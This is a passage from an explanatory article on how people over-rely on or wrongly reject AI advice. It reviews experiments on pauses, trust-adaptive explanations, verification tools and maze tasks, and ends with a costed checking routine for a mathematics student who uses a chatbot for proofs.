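The timing of a pause also seems to matter. In the science task, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds after the advice appeared before they could give a final answer, and these people made fewer mistakes in total, counting both kinds. A ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice to people with low trust, didn't help. People can use a pause to examine the advice only if it has already appeared.

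### Adapting to the user's trust

Doctors with high trust and doctors with low trust made opposite mistakes, so the same remedy can't suit both. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant add an argument for its answer when a user's trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8.

Giving people reasons to doubt the AI only when their trust is high comes closer than the other remedies to making them accept fewer wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. It cut the combined rate of these two mistakes by 19–36%, depending on the task, so people weren't just rejecting more answers overall. Giving the same reasons on every problem helped less, and in one version of the task it made people with high trust do worse than giving no reasons at all.

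The approach also worked with a real language model, the small and now old Llama 3.1 8B. At moments of low trust, people rejected 44% of its right answers when it adapted and 65% when it didn't. At moments of high trust, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%. (Both pairs of figures cover only cases where the person and the model had disagreed.)

These groups had only 30 people each, and the groups of doctors only 20. The comparisons also aren't fully random, because an assistant that adapts may change which users report low or high trust later on. A bigger obstacle for ordinary chatbots is that the assistant needs a measure of the user's trust. The participants reported their trust after every problem, just after learning the right answer. The best estimate inferred from earlier problems had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported.

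High trust is not always a mistake. A user who rates their trust at 10 out of 10 for an AI that is right 99% of the time doesn't need to see reasons for doubt with every answer. A better assistant would compare the user's trust with its own success rate on the task, though estimating that rate is itself a problem.

### Tools for checking

Another remedy is to put a way to check the answer next to it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, studied this with a chatbot that gave false information. McVerry (2026), in the Penn State article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that 477 people each asked the chatbot one health question and got a wrong answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People saw either a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer, an optional button for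 checking it, or none of these.

The icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of people clicked when it was optional. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so the fairest comparison is between people who had to click and people who had no button. But every answer was wrong, so the lower trust could mean that the button made people distrust all answers, not just wrong ones.

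In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some people still accepted wrong answers, and others rejected right ones.

Whether people checked depended more on the person than on the answer. Some checked everything, wrongly assuming that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. A realistic idea of which tasks are hard for the model could help the first group save time on easy questions and the second group catch errors on hard ones.

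People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. This is weak evidence for asking a second chatbot, because people chose their own sources and may have differed in other ways. The experiment's chatbot also gave wrong answers by design, and an ordinary chatbot could often correct them. Outside the experiment, two chatbots may well make the same mistake.

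### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain, and accept the answer if checking seems too much work. On this account, an explanation will reduce overreliance if it makes checking much quicker, but not if it takes as long to check as the task would take to do.

Five experiments with 731 people tested the account using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them real, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only its choice. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

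The highlighted route made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they can't have done this by rejecting many right answers too. Written directions ("left, up, right, up…") were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

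In another experiment on the largest mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. This fits the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which payment made people more careful, and suggests that the 10-cent payment in those experiments may have been too small to show the full effect.

Fok applies a similar idea to a wide range of experiments and concludes that explanations improve decisions only as far as they help people verify the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that fact in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But suppose the AI calls a negative film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighting may show exactly what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

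Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's advice and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stronger test would have independent judges classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

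The mazes also made checking unusually easy, because the AI's wrong routes always crossed a wall, which anyone can see. A wrong proof may have no visible fault, or one that only a specialist can see. The mathematics student can still ask for things that are quick to check, such as the exact theorem used at each step and where to find it, or a small example to which the lemma should apply. Quicker checks are worth making on more answers. In the earlier example, where a missed error costs 200, reducing the cost of a check from 20 to 2 makes checking worthwhile below 99% confidence instead of below 90%.

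### A routine for the mathematics student

The student could turn these findings into a five-step routine. The routine as a whole is untested, and some steps have better support than others.

The first step is to estimate the task's difficulty for the model from past results, before asking for the proof. If the model correctly proved 10 of 20 similar lemmas, the student puts its chance at 50%. For a textbook theorem, the student's record might suggest 98%. An experiment by Liang and colleagues partly supports this step, since people relied on an algorithm more selectively when they knew its accuracy and could assess their own. It is an inference that a personal record would have the same effect on chatbot users.

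Next, the student writes down the 50% and what a correct proof should contain. For instance, if the lemma is false for infinite sets, the proof must use the assumption that the set is finite. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment supports committing to an answer before seeing the AI's, although it tested this along with two other designs. Writing down an expectation when you have no answer of your own extends that idea, and the experiment didn't test it.

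The student then reads the proof and pauses before accepting it. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment supports pausing, at least for people whose trust is high. The advice to compare the proof with the written expectation is a sensible inference. If the proof never uses the fact that the set is finite, something is wrong, even if it reads well.

The fourth step is to choose a check based on the stakes and the time it takes. Suppose the student would lose 40 hours if an error were found after submission. Testing the lemma on a small case takes 20 minutes and finds half of all errors, while checking the proof line by line takes five hours and finds 90%. If the two checks find errors independently, the total expected hours are as follows.

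| Check | Thesis lemma (50% chance of a correct proof) | Textbook theorem (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Small case only | 10.3 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Line by line only | 7.0 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Small case, then line by line if it passes | 5.1 hours | 5.3 hours |

For the lemma, the student should check the small case first, because it will often save five hours of reading a wrong proof. For the textbook theorem, the small case is barely worth checking, and a full reading isn't worthwhile. The maze experiments support the claim that people check more when checking is easier or better rewarded. The advice in the table is calculated from the student's guesses about time and error rates, so it is only as good as those guesses.

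Finally, the student records the expectation, the result and which check found any error. The evidence for this step is indirect. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' experiment didn't become better calibrated over 15 cases, but they never learned which predictions were right. A record provides that information, and after a few dozen proofs it would also show whether small cases really expose half of the errors. If a proof has passed only the small case, the student should mark it as unconfirmed, because counting it as correct would make the model look better than it is.
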